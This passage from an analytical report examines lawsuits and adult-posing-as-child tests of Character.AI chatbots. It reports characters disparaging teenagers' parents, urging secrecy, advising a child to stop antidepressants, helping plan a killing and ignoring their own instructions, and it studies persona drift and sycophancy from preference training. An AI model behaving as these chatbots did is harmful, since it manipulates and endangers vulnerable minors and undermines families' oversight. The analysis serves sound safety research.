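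Failing to alert anyone is a different fault from urging secrecy, because it depends on the company's systems rather than on what the chatbot writes. Hero's model could only produce text, so it could not have phoned Montoya, whatever it replied. To alert anyone, the company would have needed software to detect the danger, staff or rules to judge it, and someone to contact. It may not have had a parent's details, since a 13-year-old could install the app without a parent's approval.

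A company can choose to build such a system. On the day news of the lawsuit broke, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company would try to contact the parents of users under 18 who had suicidal thoughts and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. This announcement is not evidence that alerts work. Alerts would have addressed what happened to Juliana even if all of Hero's replies had been ideal, but they would not solve the separate problem of a character telling a child to keep quiet.

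Montoya said that confiding in the app was "no different than her saying it to a wall", which is accurate in that the app alerted no one. Hero did reply, though, and warmly. A girl who has told a sympathetic listener 55 times that she wants to die may feel that she has already asked for help. In this way, the missing alert and the substitution of Hero for her family could have made each other worse, although nothing published shows how Juliana saw it.

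The closest thing to secrecy in the published chats came from a character that the Denver Post does not name. It told Juliana that it could not live without her and then wrote, "PLEASE TELL ME A CUTE LITTLE SECRET! I PROMISE NOT TO TELL ANYONE". The character did not ask her to hide anything from her parents, but a careful adult would still avoid promising to keep a child's secret, because someone else might need to know it.

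### Nina's chats about her mother

"Nina" lived in Saratoga County, New York, and loved storytelling. Her mother, P.J., sued in the Northern District of New York on 16 September 2025 (Law360, *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, 2025). According to a press release from Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), the law firm representing both families, P.J. knew about the app but believed its chatbots were for creative writing.

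Sources differ on Nina's age. The Washington Post gives it as 14, and her lawyers' press release as 15. The law firm Gibbs Mura, in *Character.AI Child Safety Risks & Injuries* (2026), calls her "then 14-year-old" when it quotes the chats. She was probably 14 during the chats in 2024 and 15 when her mother sued, which would fit all the sources. Gibbs Mura's page is weak support for this because it is marketing and puts Juliana's death in the wrong year.

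According to the complaint, which Gold quoted, one character wrote that Nina's mother was "clearly mistreating and hurting you" and was "not a good mother". Her lawyers allege that chatbots modeled on familiar characters, including some from *Harry Potter*, sought to "drive a wedge between Nina and her family". The lines about her mother are clearly hostile. They judge her as a parent, which goes further than siding with a teenager over a rule.

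Press reports do not include what Nina wrote first. The character's only information about her mother came from the conversation, so "clearly" was far too certain. Nina might have complained about a time limit, or she might have been role-playing a story with a cruel mother. Her lawyers, who have seen more of the chats, present the lines as about her real mother, but the quoted words could also refer to a fictional one. No published account suggests that P.J. mistreated her daughter. If a child did report mistreatment, a helpful reply would ask what had happened and suggest an adult or a service that could protect her, but the quoted lines do neither.

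In another conversation, Nina wrote "I want to die" as a parental time limit was about to lock the app. The complaint alleges that the chatbot kept talking and took no other action, which resembles the failure in Juliana's case. The timing also connects Nina's distress to losing access, although at most five words of context are public and she might have meant something else.

In December 2024 P.J. read about the death of Sewell Setzer, the Florida boy whose mother had filed the first suit. P.J. had already been struggling with Nina's constant wish to use the app, and she decided to block it permanently. Nina attempted suicide soon afterward and spent five days in intensive care. She had left a note saying that the chatbots "made me feel loved" or gave her "an escape into another world where I can choose what happens".

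The timing suggests that Nina had become strongly attached to the chatbots and that losing them contributed to the attempt. It does not show that the hostile lines about her mother contributed. In the published part of the note, Nina writes about love and escape and accuses nobody. The hostile lines might have made the block seem like more mistreatment, but that is a guess about what she was thinking.

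The wish for another world also appears in Juliana's case. She and Setzer both repeatedly wrote "I will shift" in their journals, which police linked to the idea of moving one's consciousness into a desired reality. Juliana discussed the idea with Hero, but it also circulates on online forums, so she may not have found it through the chatbot.

Nina survived and stopped using the app, and her lawyers say she is "back to her old self". Their account is more believable because they had a financial reason to emphasize lasting harm. She did much better than J.F. after losing the chatbots, which fits the view that the app was a large part of her trouble. Her recovery could also reflect the treatment and attention that followed the attempt.

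### Hostility, secrecy and substitution in the three cases

The public evidence supports different behaviors for each child:

| Child | Hostility | Secrecy | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.F. | Strong. Screenshots show several characters disparaging his parents. | Limited. One character told him that his parents did not sound like people who would care about his injuries. | Limited. His mother says he almost wanted the characters to be his real friends. |
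| Juliana | None published about her parents. Hero was mildly critical of her friends. | None published from Hero, which advised her to tell people and see a therapist. | Strongest of the three. Hero offered constant company, and she told it of suicidal thoughts that her parents did not know about. |
| Nina | Direct but thin. Her lawyers quote a character condemning her mother, without Nina's own messages. | None published. | Moderate. Her note says the chatbots made her feel loved, and her lawyers say she withdrew from family and friends. |

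The claim that the chatbots asked the children to keep secrets has the weakest support. All three children did keep something from their parents. J.F. told a character that his parents did not know about their chat, Juliana never mentioned the app, and Nina's mother misunderstood what her daughter was doing on it. Teenagers hide things without encouragement, though, so their silence is poor evidence for the claim. The other characters on Juliana's phone might have asked her for secrecy, but the published excerpts contain no such request.

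A single authentic screenshot is enough to show that a chatbot insulted a parent, but showing that it replaced one requires knowing whom the child confided in before, whom she confided in later and why that changed. There is good evidence of what Hero offered Juliana and how often she confided in it. The evidence that this is why she stopped confiding in her mother is weaker, and comes mainly from Montoya's memory of their earlier relationship.

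Her parents' word "severed" describes an outcome that hostility, secrecy or substitution could each produce, as could depression without any chatbot. How to prevent it depends on the cause. A filter that blocked insults about parents would have caught the lines about Nina's mother but none of Hero's published replies.

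## Tests in which adults posed as children

Researchers who pose as children can choose which characters to talk to and save both sides of every conversation. In 2025 two American advocacy groups spent about 50 hours talking to Character.AI chatbots from accounts registered to minors. *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), by ParentsTogether Action with Heat Initiative, reports 669 harmful replies, about one every four and a half minutes. Both groups want the site closed to users under 18, so they had a reason to look for harm, but they published their full transcripts for others to check.

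### What ParentsTogether Action counted

Researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15 and opened an account for each. The site's minimum age was 13, so they overstated the 12-year-old's age on her account but told each character that she was 12. For each child, they picked ten characters that suited the child's interests and had at least 5,000 previous interactions.

The researchers talked to each character for 15 minutes and gave the child's age within the first five minutes. They then dropped 24 of the 50 characters for offering no ideas of their own, not engaging with the user's topics or showing no curiosity about the user. They had longer conversations, of 30 to 60 minutes, with the other 26. The first round took 12.5 hours, so about three quarters of the time went to characters that had shown some initiative. Selecting characters this way is sensible when looking for harmful replies,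 but it probably produces more of them per hour than a random choice would.

ParentsTogether Action counts each reply with harmful content as one harmful interaction, however many sentences it has. One conversation can therefore add dozens to the count. The report does not give the total number of replies, so the share that were harmful is unknown.

| Category | Harmful replies | Listed behaviors that concern secrecy or family |
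|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | Encouraging a child to hide the relationship from parents or other adults |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | Encouraging lies or secrets; undermining trust in friends and family |
| Violence, harm to self and harm to others | 98 | None |
| Mental health risks | 58 | None, though the report puts one case of hiding something from parents here |
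| Racism and hate speech | 44 | None |

The report shows that several characters encouraged secrecy, but it gives no separate figure for how often they did. The 173 replies classified as manipulation also include claims to be human and requests for more time together, and many of the 296 classified as grooming may not mention parents. The list of harms includes "excessive praise" and "mimicking human connection", so an affectionate remark could count as much as advice to deceive a parent. The report also gives no measure of how often two researchers would have classified the same reply the same way.

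### Who introduced the secrets

Amanda Kloer, one of the researchers, told CBS News that when she posed as a 13-year-old, a "therapist" chatbot told her to stop taking antidepressants and showed her how to hide this from her mother. She said an "art teacher" chatbot offered her a relationship as long as she hid it from her parents.

The report differs from Kloer's account on some details. It attributes the medication advice to Rey, a character from *Star Wars*. Its summary of the art teacher's chat includes promises of secrecy but no condition about parents. The child in that chat is 12, while Kloer remembered posing as a 10-year-old. She may have mixed up some conversations or been describing parts that the summary omits.

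The researchers raised sensitive topics in some conversations and the characters did so in others, but the report does not give the number of each. In the conversation with Rey, the tester, posing as "Emma", mentioned taking medication for depression. Rey asked whether she had tried skipping it, suggested stopping even after she said a doctor had prescribed it, and then explained how to keep this from her parents.

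Two characters gave "Amir", aged 14, better advice at first. When he complained to Gwen Stacy, a character from the *Spider-Man* stories, that his parents and school kept him from talking to her, she suggested negotiating with his parents or setting aside certain days. He then proposed sneaking his phone into school, and she called it a great idea and told him how. A homework helper advised him to talk to his parents about his online friends, but later agreed to pretend to be a school friend when it texted him, so that his parents wouldn't worry. The tester suggested the deception in both chats. The count includes the bad replies but not the sensible ones that came before them.

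Other conversations fall in between. "River", also 14, worried that their parents would disapprove of an 18-year-old boyfriend character. The character suggested keeping the relationship secret and assured River that the parents "won't suspect a thing." When River wished the parents would leave town for a weekend, the character came up with a plan to lure them away with an invitation to a fake wedding.

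One character cast doubt on a child's friendships with little prompting. Emma told Eeyore, the gloomy donkey from *Winnie-the-Pooh*, that only two people had come to her birthday party. He suggested that they had come to make fun of her, which she said had never occurred to her. This would be cruel to tell a lonely 13-year-old, though it fits Eeyore's character.

A tester told a character based on the football player Patrick Mahomes that his mom said he was talking to an AI. The character said she "must be losing her mind", in a reply published on ParentsTogether Action's website. The mother was right, and the character insulted her to keep up its claim to be Mahomes.

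The chatbots sent all these replies in 2025 to accounts registered to minors, after the company had introduced a separate model for them. That model did not prevent secrecy or hostility, although filters stopped some messages. When Emma tried to describe self-harm, for example, the site blocked her message and offered a helpline.

### The tests in the Texas complaint

It is harder to argue that the tester led the conversation in an earlier test, from August 2024. According to the *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act*, a tester opened an account posing as a child who had turned 13 that day and talked to characters that the app recommended. In the conversation with a character called CEO, the tester wrote 80 words and the character wrote 4,135. The tester's lines included "What's wrong?" and "How can I help, dad?", and the scene became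 abusive.

The model wrote about 98% of the conversation. After a few exchanges in a chat like this, most of the text in the context window is the character's, and a slight shift in one reply can grow in later replies with almost no input from the user. In the published lines, the tester doesn't ask for anything abusive.

But word count is a poor measure of who controlled the conversation. A role-play character may answer two words with several paragraphs whatever the subject, and a user can approve a whole plan with "yes". The ratio also doesn't reflect any premise set before the conversation began. The tester called a character named CEO "dad", so the character's maker had probably already set up a story about a parent and child. To find out who led the role-play, a reader would have to go through the transcript, which the lawyers attached to the complaint, and mark who introduced each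 new element.

In several of the lawyers' other tests, the user steered the conversation much more. A tester posing as a high school student told a character called Serial Killer that he wanted to kill a rival, and it spent an hour helping him plan the killing. It also told him to ignore the site's notice that characters are not real. Another tester, posing as a 13-year-old, asked a character called Brainstormer where to hide drugs and got suggestions. A character called Psychotherapist assured a man who confessed to abusing a child that it would not report him. All three users stated what they wanted, so these tests are evidence that the system would assist with a harmful aim, but they provide little evidence about whether it would suggest one.

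None of these three tests concerns a child's parents. The closest case, which the lawyers took from a November 2024 article on the website Futurism, involves a character that urged a 15-year-old "to keep the conversation". The next word is missing from the complaint and was presumably "secret". The character's public profile said it had "abusive tendencies", so its maker had asked for something like this behavior.

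### Audits of other chatbots

Two medical studies put the same scenarios to several chatbots. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025) comes closest to measuring isolation. Clark posed as three troubled teenagers and asked ten chatbots, including two therapist characters on Character.AI, to approve six bad ideas. Nine of the ten approved when a depressed 15-year-old girl wanted to stay in her room for a month without human contact, so at least one of the Character.AI characters must have approved. None approved of trying cocaine, and only one approved of taking a knife to school. Clark reports 19 approvals out of 60, or 32%, although the figures in both of his tables add up to 20.

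Clark also praised the chatbots for being supportive and pressed them for a clear answer, and several objected at first and then agreed. His 90% figure is the rate at which chatbots agreed with a girl who had already decided to isolate herself and kept asking, not the rate at which they would propose isolation. Approval did not always mean keeping the plan secret, since some of the chatbots offered to write a letter defending it to her parents. In another scenario, an adult teacher had asked a 14-year-old boy on a date, and six of the ten chatbots did not suggest that he turn to an adult for support.

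*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) reports a stricter test, in which one researcher posing as a teenager gave standardized prompts about suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use to 15 companion chatbots and ten general assistants. Two pediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them. The companions recognized that the teenager needed more help in 40% of conversations, compared with 90% for the assistants, and referred the teenager to a specific resource in 11%, compared with 73%.

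The prompts were the same, so differences in what the tester asked are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. However, companions and assistants differ in their models, instructions and safety training, and the study can't separate their effects. It also checked whether chatbots failed to advise users to get help, not whether they advised users to hide something.

Other audits don't report how often chatbots encouraged secrecy either. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) tested Character.AI for manipulation, control and other harms, using accounts modeled on teenagers. The characters refused many requests, but for some testers the protections seemed to disappear in voice mode. Testers also found characters that gave useful guidance on friendships and difficult conversations. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examined five companion apps for manipulative design and gamification,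 mainly in their interfaces.

Consumer Federation of America (2026) tested chatbot characters in long conversations about antidepressants. Two characters eventually supported lowering the dose under the chatbot's supervision, and one encouraged the user to follow its advice over a doctor's. This resembles Rey's advice to Emma. The safeguards weakened as the conversations went on, so a short test could miss such replies.

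### After the ban on open-ended chat

No published study appears to have repeated the secrecy tests since Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025. The following month, CBS News reported that *60 Minutes* journalists had easily reached the adult version by lying about their age. When they wrote that they wanted to die, a link to mental health resources appeared, but they could dismiss it and keep chatting. The journalists did not report whether characters still encouraged secrecy.

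eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists age checks and the restriction on open-ended chat among the changes that Character.AI had made or planned, but its findings cover July to September 2025. The age checks matter because a child who gets past them will use a version meant for adults. The two Character.AI therapists in Clark's study required users to affirm that they were 18, then readily talked to users who gave a much younger age.

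Some teenagers also lost access to chatbots they valued. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, quotes one user who wrote that an app had helped with their mental health but that, as a minor, they could no longer use it. A retest that counted only harmful replies would not measure this loss.

### From a count to a rate or a cause

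"One harmful reply every five minutes" is easily read as what a child could expect from the site, but it depends on what the testers chose to talk about. If conversations fall into types such as homework, adventure stories and complaints about parents, the overall rate of replies that encourage secrecy is

R = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ,

where w is each type's share of all replies and h is the fraction of replies of that type that encourage secrecy. Testers can estimate h for the types they try. But they also choose how much of each type to include, so their own w may be far from that of ordinary users.

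In *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026) analyzed what 3,363 young Americans typed into 88 chatbot apps, as recorded by a keyboard supplied with a parental monitoring app. They grouped the messages by day, counting each user's messages to each app separately. Of these days, 62% involved using the chatbot as a tool, 9% general role-play, 8% romantic role-play and 6% talking to it as a friend. Role-play was more common on companion apps. The median was six messages per user per app in a day, but one user sent 2,865, so the testers' long conversations probably resemble heavy use more than typical use. The researchers did not see the chatbots' replies, so they could not estimate h.

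Surveys do ask ordinary users about harm. *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17. Among chatbot users, 47.1% said they had experienced at least one harm, and 23.1% felt manipulated or pressured. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* reports that 13-year-olds were more likely than older teenagers to say a chatbot had pressured them to reveal secrets, which is different from being told to keep secrets from parents. The answers also depend on memory and cover chatbots in general.

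The counts don't identify a cause either. No child read the replies in these tests, so the tests can't show how such replies affect a child. ParentsTogether Action had no comparison group. The same characters might have encouraged secrecy on adult accounts too, or they might have done so only after a tester complained about parents.

Researchers running a controlled version of these tests would keep the conversation the same up to a certain point and change one thing, such as the character's definition, what the user says about the parents, or who first mentions hiding something. They would generate perhaps a hundred replies from each version, since any single reply could be a fluke. People who did not know which version they were reading would then mark each reply as encouraging secrecy, discouraging it or neither. Hostility that appeared only with a possessive character would be better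 explained by role-play completion, while hostility that followed the user's complaints regardless of the character would be better explained by sycophancy.

Outsiders could do much of this with ordinary accounts by requesting new replies to the same message. They can no longer compare adults' and minors' accounts in open-ended chat. Testing engagement tuning would require two models that differ only in that tuning, which the company would have to supply.

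## How role-play completion can turn a character against a user's parents

Role-play completion assumes less about the company and its model than the other three explanations. It requires only that the model continue a text plausibly, and that the text be one in which someone would plausibly disparage a teenager's parents. The model doesn't need an aim, and nobody needs to have tuned the chatbot to isolate anyone.

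J.F.'s lawyers suggest this in parts of the *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act*. They write that the replies about his parents resemble the "outrage" of internet forums and social media, which AI companies often use as training data. They also compare the way Shonie confided in him about self-harm to the secret-sharing that online groomers use, and think the training data probably contained examples of this tactic. They are guessing, because only the company knows what it trained the model on.

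### The idea of role-play

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes an ordinary chatbot as a language model plus a hidden text that opens every conversation. Like the text from Character.AI's form, this hidden text briefly describes the character and gives sample dialogue. The model then continues the text in character.

The description is short, though, and Shanahan and colleagues argue that the conversation extends or overwrites the original character, and that users can move a chatbot into a very different role without meaning to. The new role depends on the tone and subject of the chat and on the characters in the training text, which includes novels, screenplays and interviews. The love triangle is a familiar plot, for example, so in the right conversation a chatbot will start to play the rejected lover. The controlling parent and the friend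 who sees through that parent are at least as familiar, so a chatbot could start to play the friend in the same way.

The model also doesn't settle on one character at the start. The paper compares this to a chatbot playing 20 questions without ever picking an object. The chatbot gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, but if the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that also fits. Similarly, a character who has just met J.F. could still turn out to be a loyal friend, a cynic or a sensible older brother, and each reply rules out some of these.

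*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, separates the model that produces the text (the simulator) from the characters that appear in it (the simulacra). Janus points out that the model would just as readily write a character with the opposite goals, or put obstacles in a character's way for the sake of the story. Training on prediction also rewards realistic text, whether or not it is true. When a character wrote that J.F.'s parents "just don't care", the model was writing what somebody in that scene might say, and need not have estimated how much the parents cared.

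Both works are about *base models*, which developers train only to predict text. Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how well their description fits a model after fine-tuning. Character.AI built its models for conversation, so applying the idea to J.F.'s chats requires evidence that fine-tuned models behave this way too.

### From a complaint to a hostile reply

Suppose a user writes that his parents take his phone at night. Sentences like this appear in several kinds of text, each with its own usual reply. An advice columnist asks what happened and suggests a calm talk. In a venting thread, strangers take the poster's side and call the parents controlling. In a novel about teenagers, a rebellious friend might tell him to climb out of the window. In a forbidden romance, the lover resents the parents for keeping the couple apart.

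If g stands for one of these genres, the probability of a particular reply is

P(reply | context) = Σ_g P(g | context) × P(reply | g, context).

The first factor is how strongly the text so far points to a genre. The second is how likely the reply would be in that genre. The formula works as a description whether or not the model represents genres internally. A character's definition mostly affects the first factor, because a possessive boyfriend makes romance more likely and a tutor makes advice more likely. The user's complaint also affects it, so even a kind character can drift toward the venting thread if most of the recent text looks like one.

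Once the model has written a reply, the reply becomes part of the context. The weight of each genre then changes by Bayes' rule:

P(g | context, reply) = P(g | context) × P(reply | g, context) / P(reply | context).

Hostile replies are much more common in venting threads than in advice columns, so a hostile reply makes the conversation look more like a venting thread, which makes another more likely.

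### An example with invented numbers

This example uses three genres and invented figures. Replies are hostile 5% of the time in advice, 60% in venting and 40% in forbidden romance. After the user's first complaint, the weights are 60% for advice, 30% for venting and 10% for forbidden romance. The user's next two messages are neutral ("yeah", "I guess"), so only the character's replies change the weights. The table shows a conversation in which the first two replies happen to be hostile.

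| | Advice | Venting | Forbidden romance | Chance that the next reply is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1, after the complaint | 60% | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| Turn 2, after one hostile reply | 12% | 72% | 16% | 50% |
| Turn 3, after two hostile replies | 1% | 86% | 13% | 57% |

The 25% in the first row is 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40. Venting contributes 0.18, so after one hostile reply its weight is 0.18 / 0.25, or 72%. The chance of hostility can't rise above 60% in this example, because that is the rate in the most hostile genre. It could go higher only if the replies within a genre got harsher as the scene went on, as they do in many stories.

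If the first reply is friendly instead, the chance that the next one is hostile falls to 17%, and after two friendly replies it falls to 11%. The same user making the same complaint to the same character can therefore end up in a very different conversation because of one random draw.

The average chance of a hostile reply, however, is still 25%, because it rises to 50% in a quarter of the conversations and falls to 17% in the rest. Compounding by itself makes hostile replies cluster in some conversations without making them more common overall. In this example, about 7% of conversations contain three hostile replies in a row, compared with under 2% if each reply had an independent 25% chance of being hostile, and 56% contain no hostile replies. Lawyers who searched 20 such conversations would probably find one or two that were hostile throughout and about 11 with no hostility at all.

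For hostility to increase across all conversations, something else has to raise it, such as a user who keeps complaining, stories in which conflicts escalate, or training that favors agreement. A user can also reduce it. Suppose that after one hostile reply the user writes, "They're actually pretty nice", and that this message is ten times as likely in an advice conversation as in the other two genres. The chance of another hostile reply would then drop from 50% to 27%. J.F. instead answered a hostile reply with "You're right".

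### Research on how models hold a persona

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives some support for this kind of updating. It also treats language models as Bayesian, with each example in the context changing the weight of hidden concepts according to how well they predict it. In its experiments, belief in a concept rose slowly as examples accumulated, then suddenly, then leveled off. The invented numbers follow a similar pattern. Each hostile reply multiplies the odds of venting rather than advice by 12, from 1 to 2, to 6 to 1, to 72 to 1. If real chats work this way, a character could seem reasonable for some time and then turn hostile within a reply or two.

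The most relevant evidence on tuned models comes from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which studied three models whose internal computations outsiders can examine. The researchers recorded each model's internal activity as it played hundreds of roles, including consultants, bards and ghosts. In all three models, the biggest difference was between roles that resemble a helpful AI assistant and roles that don't, so the researchers could measure how far a model had moved from its default persona at any point in a conversation. They found nearly the same pattern in the base version of one model, which suggests that models learn their range of characters from ordinary text before anyone trains them to be assistants.

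Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Messages in which the user disclosed something painful were among those that moved them furthest. Nobody had asked the models to play a part or tried to trick them into misbehaving. A Character.AI character is meant to be someone other than an assistant, so it probably starts about as far from the assistant persona as these models drifted, although the study did not test Character.AI.

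Drifting away from the assistant persona is not harmful in itself. In another experiment, a model answered a harmless question in one of 275 roles and then received a harmful request. It complied more often when the role was further from the assistant, but the correlation was only moderate. An angel and a demon were about equally far away, yet the demon role led to more harmful answers. A character's identity therefore matters as well as its distance from the assistant, so someone who makes a character called Bully Xiao has some responsibility for how it behaves.

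One finding counts against a strong version of compounding. The user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in how assistant-like the next reply was, but only about 10% of the variation in how much that had changed since the model's previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that how assistant-like the model is depends mostly on what the user has just written, and much less on how assistant-like it was before. If hostility works the same way, one cruel reply would not be enough to make a character continue being cruel.

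But the user's message is also a response to the conversation. If a character tells a boy that his parents are ruining his life and he replies with a longer list of grievances, that list can prompt another cruel reply even if the model gives little weight to its own earlier one. Their measure also tracks how assistant-like a reply is, so a loyal friend who attacks the parents might score the same as one who defends them.

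### How romance and confidant scripts produce secrecy

A character may keep secrets from a user's parents without ever criticizing them. In a forbidden romance, the couple hide their messages and invent excuses because telling the parents would end the story. In scenes between confidants, people become close by exchanging secrets, and one of them usually promises not to tell. A model that continues either kind of scene will write characters who keep secrets out of affection.

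Several replies in the record fit these scripts, such as Shonie's confession of self-harm to J.F. and the promise of secrecy that one of Juliana's characters made. The fake wedding invitation in the advocacy groups' 2025 tests resembles a romantic comedy plot more than a practical way to keep a relationship secret, since there were simpler ways to do that.

A model can follow the confidant script without playing a romantic character. In a case study by Lu and colleagues, a user told Qwen, an ordinary assistant model, that they were afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience. Qwen presented itself as "someone who will always listen without judgment". When the user later decided never to talk to anyone else, Qwen promised to stay forever and added, "I will never ask you to change that".

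The researchers then replayed the user's exact messages while keeping the model's internal activity within its usual range for an assistant, a method they call *activation capping*. This time Qwen was still supportive but gently suggested contact with other people, so the difference came from the model's persona, not the user's words. This is the closest published experiment to what the families describe, but it is a single conversation, a person or another AI model was imitating the user, and the researchers chose it as an illustration. Across 1,100 prompts that used a persona to get harmful answers, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability, so companies have at least one promising way to limit this kind of drift.

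In another case study from Lu and colleagues, the user came to believe that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen replied, apparently about one of them, "But she can't see what you see". The researchers describe Qwen's replies as sycophantic. The line would also suit a story about a misunderstood genius, and it's impossible to tell from the text alone which description is better.

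### Hero and J.F.'s characters

From August to early November 2023, J.F. and Juliana Peralta were both talking to characters on Character.AI. His characters disparaged his parents, while Hero, one of hers, urged her to turn to other people and a therapist, as The Washington Post reported.

Role-play completion can explain both sets of replies. In the game he comes from, Hero is the responsible eldest of a group of friends, and a friend like that would tell her to go. A character named Bully Xiao would be expected to act like a bully.

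The two cases differ in much more than the characters. J.F. complained about his parents, while Juliana's early complaints were about her friends, and Hero hinted that those friends had no time for her. The characters responded to what each teenager was upset about in more similar ways than the headlines suggest. If Juliana mentioned her appointment without objecting to it, encouraging her to go was also the easy reply. J.F. might have received the same encouragement about an appointment he didn't mind.

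The evidence was also collected differently. Reporters read Juliana's chats with Hero at length, while J.F.'s lawyers chose which of his to publish, so his characters may have written many sensible replies that the public has never seen. The company could also have updated its model between April and August. A fair comparison would test Hero with J.F.'s complaints and J.F.'s characters with Juliana's.

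J.F.'s own chats allow a second comparison, between different characters talking to the same user. Bully Xiao, Astolfo, a psychologist and a crewmate from *Among Us* have little in common. Crewmates are cartoon astronauts with hardly any personality, yet this one called J.F.'s parents "weird and controlling", according to the Texas complaint. If the characters' definitions had determined most of what they wrote, they should have disagreed more about his parents. They all ran on the same model and were responding to J.F.'s grievances, so his side of the conversation probably mattered more than who the character was. That is consistent with both role-play completion and sycophancy. However, the lawyers were looking for hostile lines and would have left out a character who defended his mother.

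### Characters that broke their instructions

A tester whose work appears in the Texas complaint tried to control characters through their definitions. In June 2024 the tester created Beth Dutton, based on a character in the television series *Yellowstone*, with the instruction that she "would never fall in love with anyone" or kiss anyone. After a few exchanges, Beth kissed the tester. The definition of a second character, Maggie Lawson, included the statement "I hate telling stories" and an instruction never to agree to tell one. When the tester asked for a story about Montana, Maggie told one immediately.

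The third character, Clean Talker, had instructions in several fields never to curse, but it listed curse words on request. When the tester asked again in a new chat window, it was reluctant at first and then gave a few.

These tests are good evidence that a written definition doesn't control what a character writes. A maker who had told Astolfo never to criticize a user's parents could not have relied on that instruction. But the definition clearly had some effect, since Clean Talker hesitated in the second conversation. The complaint describes only three characters and very few conversations, the tester was looking for failures, and the app had changed since J.F. used it in 2023. It is also unknown whether other characters followed their instructions.

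The lawyers blame training that makes the model helpful and agreeable, which they say overrides whatever the maker wrote. This explains Maggie and Clean Talker well, because both did exactly what the user asked. Completion could also produce their replies, since a request followed by the thing requested is one of the most common sequences in written text. But it explains them less well, because a woman who hates telling stories would normally complain first.

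Beth is a better example of role-play completion. In a scene that is turning romantic, a kiss is a likely next event, and one sentence in the definition has to outweigh everything written since. Lu and colleagues cite a finding by Li and others that a persona set in a model's instructions weakens within a few turns because the model attends less to those instructions as the conversation grows. The instruction may even have made the kiss more likely, because when a novelist writes that a woman would never fall in love with anyone, readers expect that she will.

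### Whether genre can explain any reply

That last argument should make a reader suspicious, because it can explain any reply. If Beth had refused the kiss, we could have said that she was staying in character then too. If a character tells J.F. to call a hotline, we can say the genre is the concerned friend, and if it tells him that his parents don't care, we can say it is the cynical friend. Anyone can invent a genre after reading a reply, and the formula doesn't rule this out, because it is a rule of probability that holds for any way of sorting texts into kinds. Janus's *Simulators* makes a similar point about goals, that anything can trivially be described as maximizing something.

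Some of the evidence shows how tempting it is to explain a chatbot's output after the fact. In the advocacy groups' tests, a chatbot playing Rey from *Star Wars* asked a girl whether she had tried skipping her antidepressants, which nothing in *Star Wars* would suggest. The girl's mention of medication may have led the chatbot to imitate online threads about quitting it, but nobody would have predicted that from the character.

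Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the genre before they see the chatbot's reply. One group would read only the conversation up to that point and label its genre. Another would measure how often characters in human-written scenes of each genre attack the parents or ask for secrecy. Weighting those rates by how often each genre appears in the conversations gives a predicted overall rate, which researchers can compare with the rate in the chatbot's actual replies.

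- Hostility without a cue. A homework tutor should almost never criticize a user's parents if nobody has mentioned a conflict with them. If tutors did so regularly, the cause would be something other than the scene.
- Hostility that survives a change of scene. If the user writes that he and his mother have made up, the character should usually be pleased for him, as characters in such scenes are. A character that kept looking for new faults in her would be hard to explain this way.
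- The same message in every regenerated reply when the scene is still open. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot that is making things up will produce very different answers when a user regenerates its reply. Early in a chat with an ordinary friend character, some replies should side with the parents. Near-uniform hostility there would count against the account, but late in a bitter scene it would prove little.
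- A rate above that of the training text. If the finished model is much more hostile than its own base version when both continue the same conversations, the fine-tuning or preference training added the difference.

Nothing in the public record clearly breaks these rules, but the record barely tests them. J.F.'s characters had plenty of cues. Nobody has published regenerated replies to his messages, and the excerpts don't include a scene where he made peace with his mother. The comparison with the base version would be the most informative, because it could show what the model learned from human writing and what the company's later training added. Only the company, or the buyer of its models, could run that comparison.

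## How training for agreement amplifies complaints about parents

Preference training, which favors the replies people like, could make a finished chatbot more hostile to parents than its base version, because people who complain about their parents often like to hear that they are right. This could happen even if the raters have no opinion about anyone's parents, as long as they prefer sympathy to a question or an objection slightly more often than not.

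J.F.'s lawyers make a version of this argument in the *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act*. They call the replies to his grievances "sycophantic" and blame design choices "such as over-emphasizing preference alignment". This is an allegation about how the company trained its model, and the only source they cite for it there is a magazine essay about AI companions in general.

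### From ratings to replies

Developers take a prompt, which can include a whole conversation, and show a rater two replies to it. The rater picks the better one. Raters may be paid workers with written instructions or ordinary users of the app. From many such choices, the developers fit the reward model, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula for paired comparisons:

P(rater prefers A to B | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

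Here x is the prompt and r is the score that the reward model gives a reply. If two replies have equal scores, raters should choose each one half the time, and the larger the gap between the scores, the more often they should choose the higher-scoring reply. The developers adjust the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This step does not check which reply is true or wise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference labels are not ground truth, and that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

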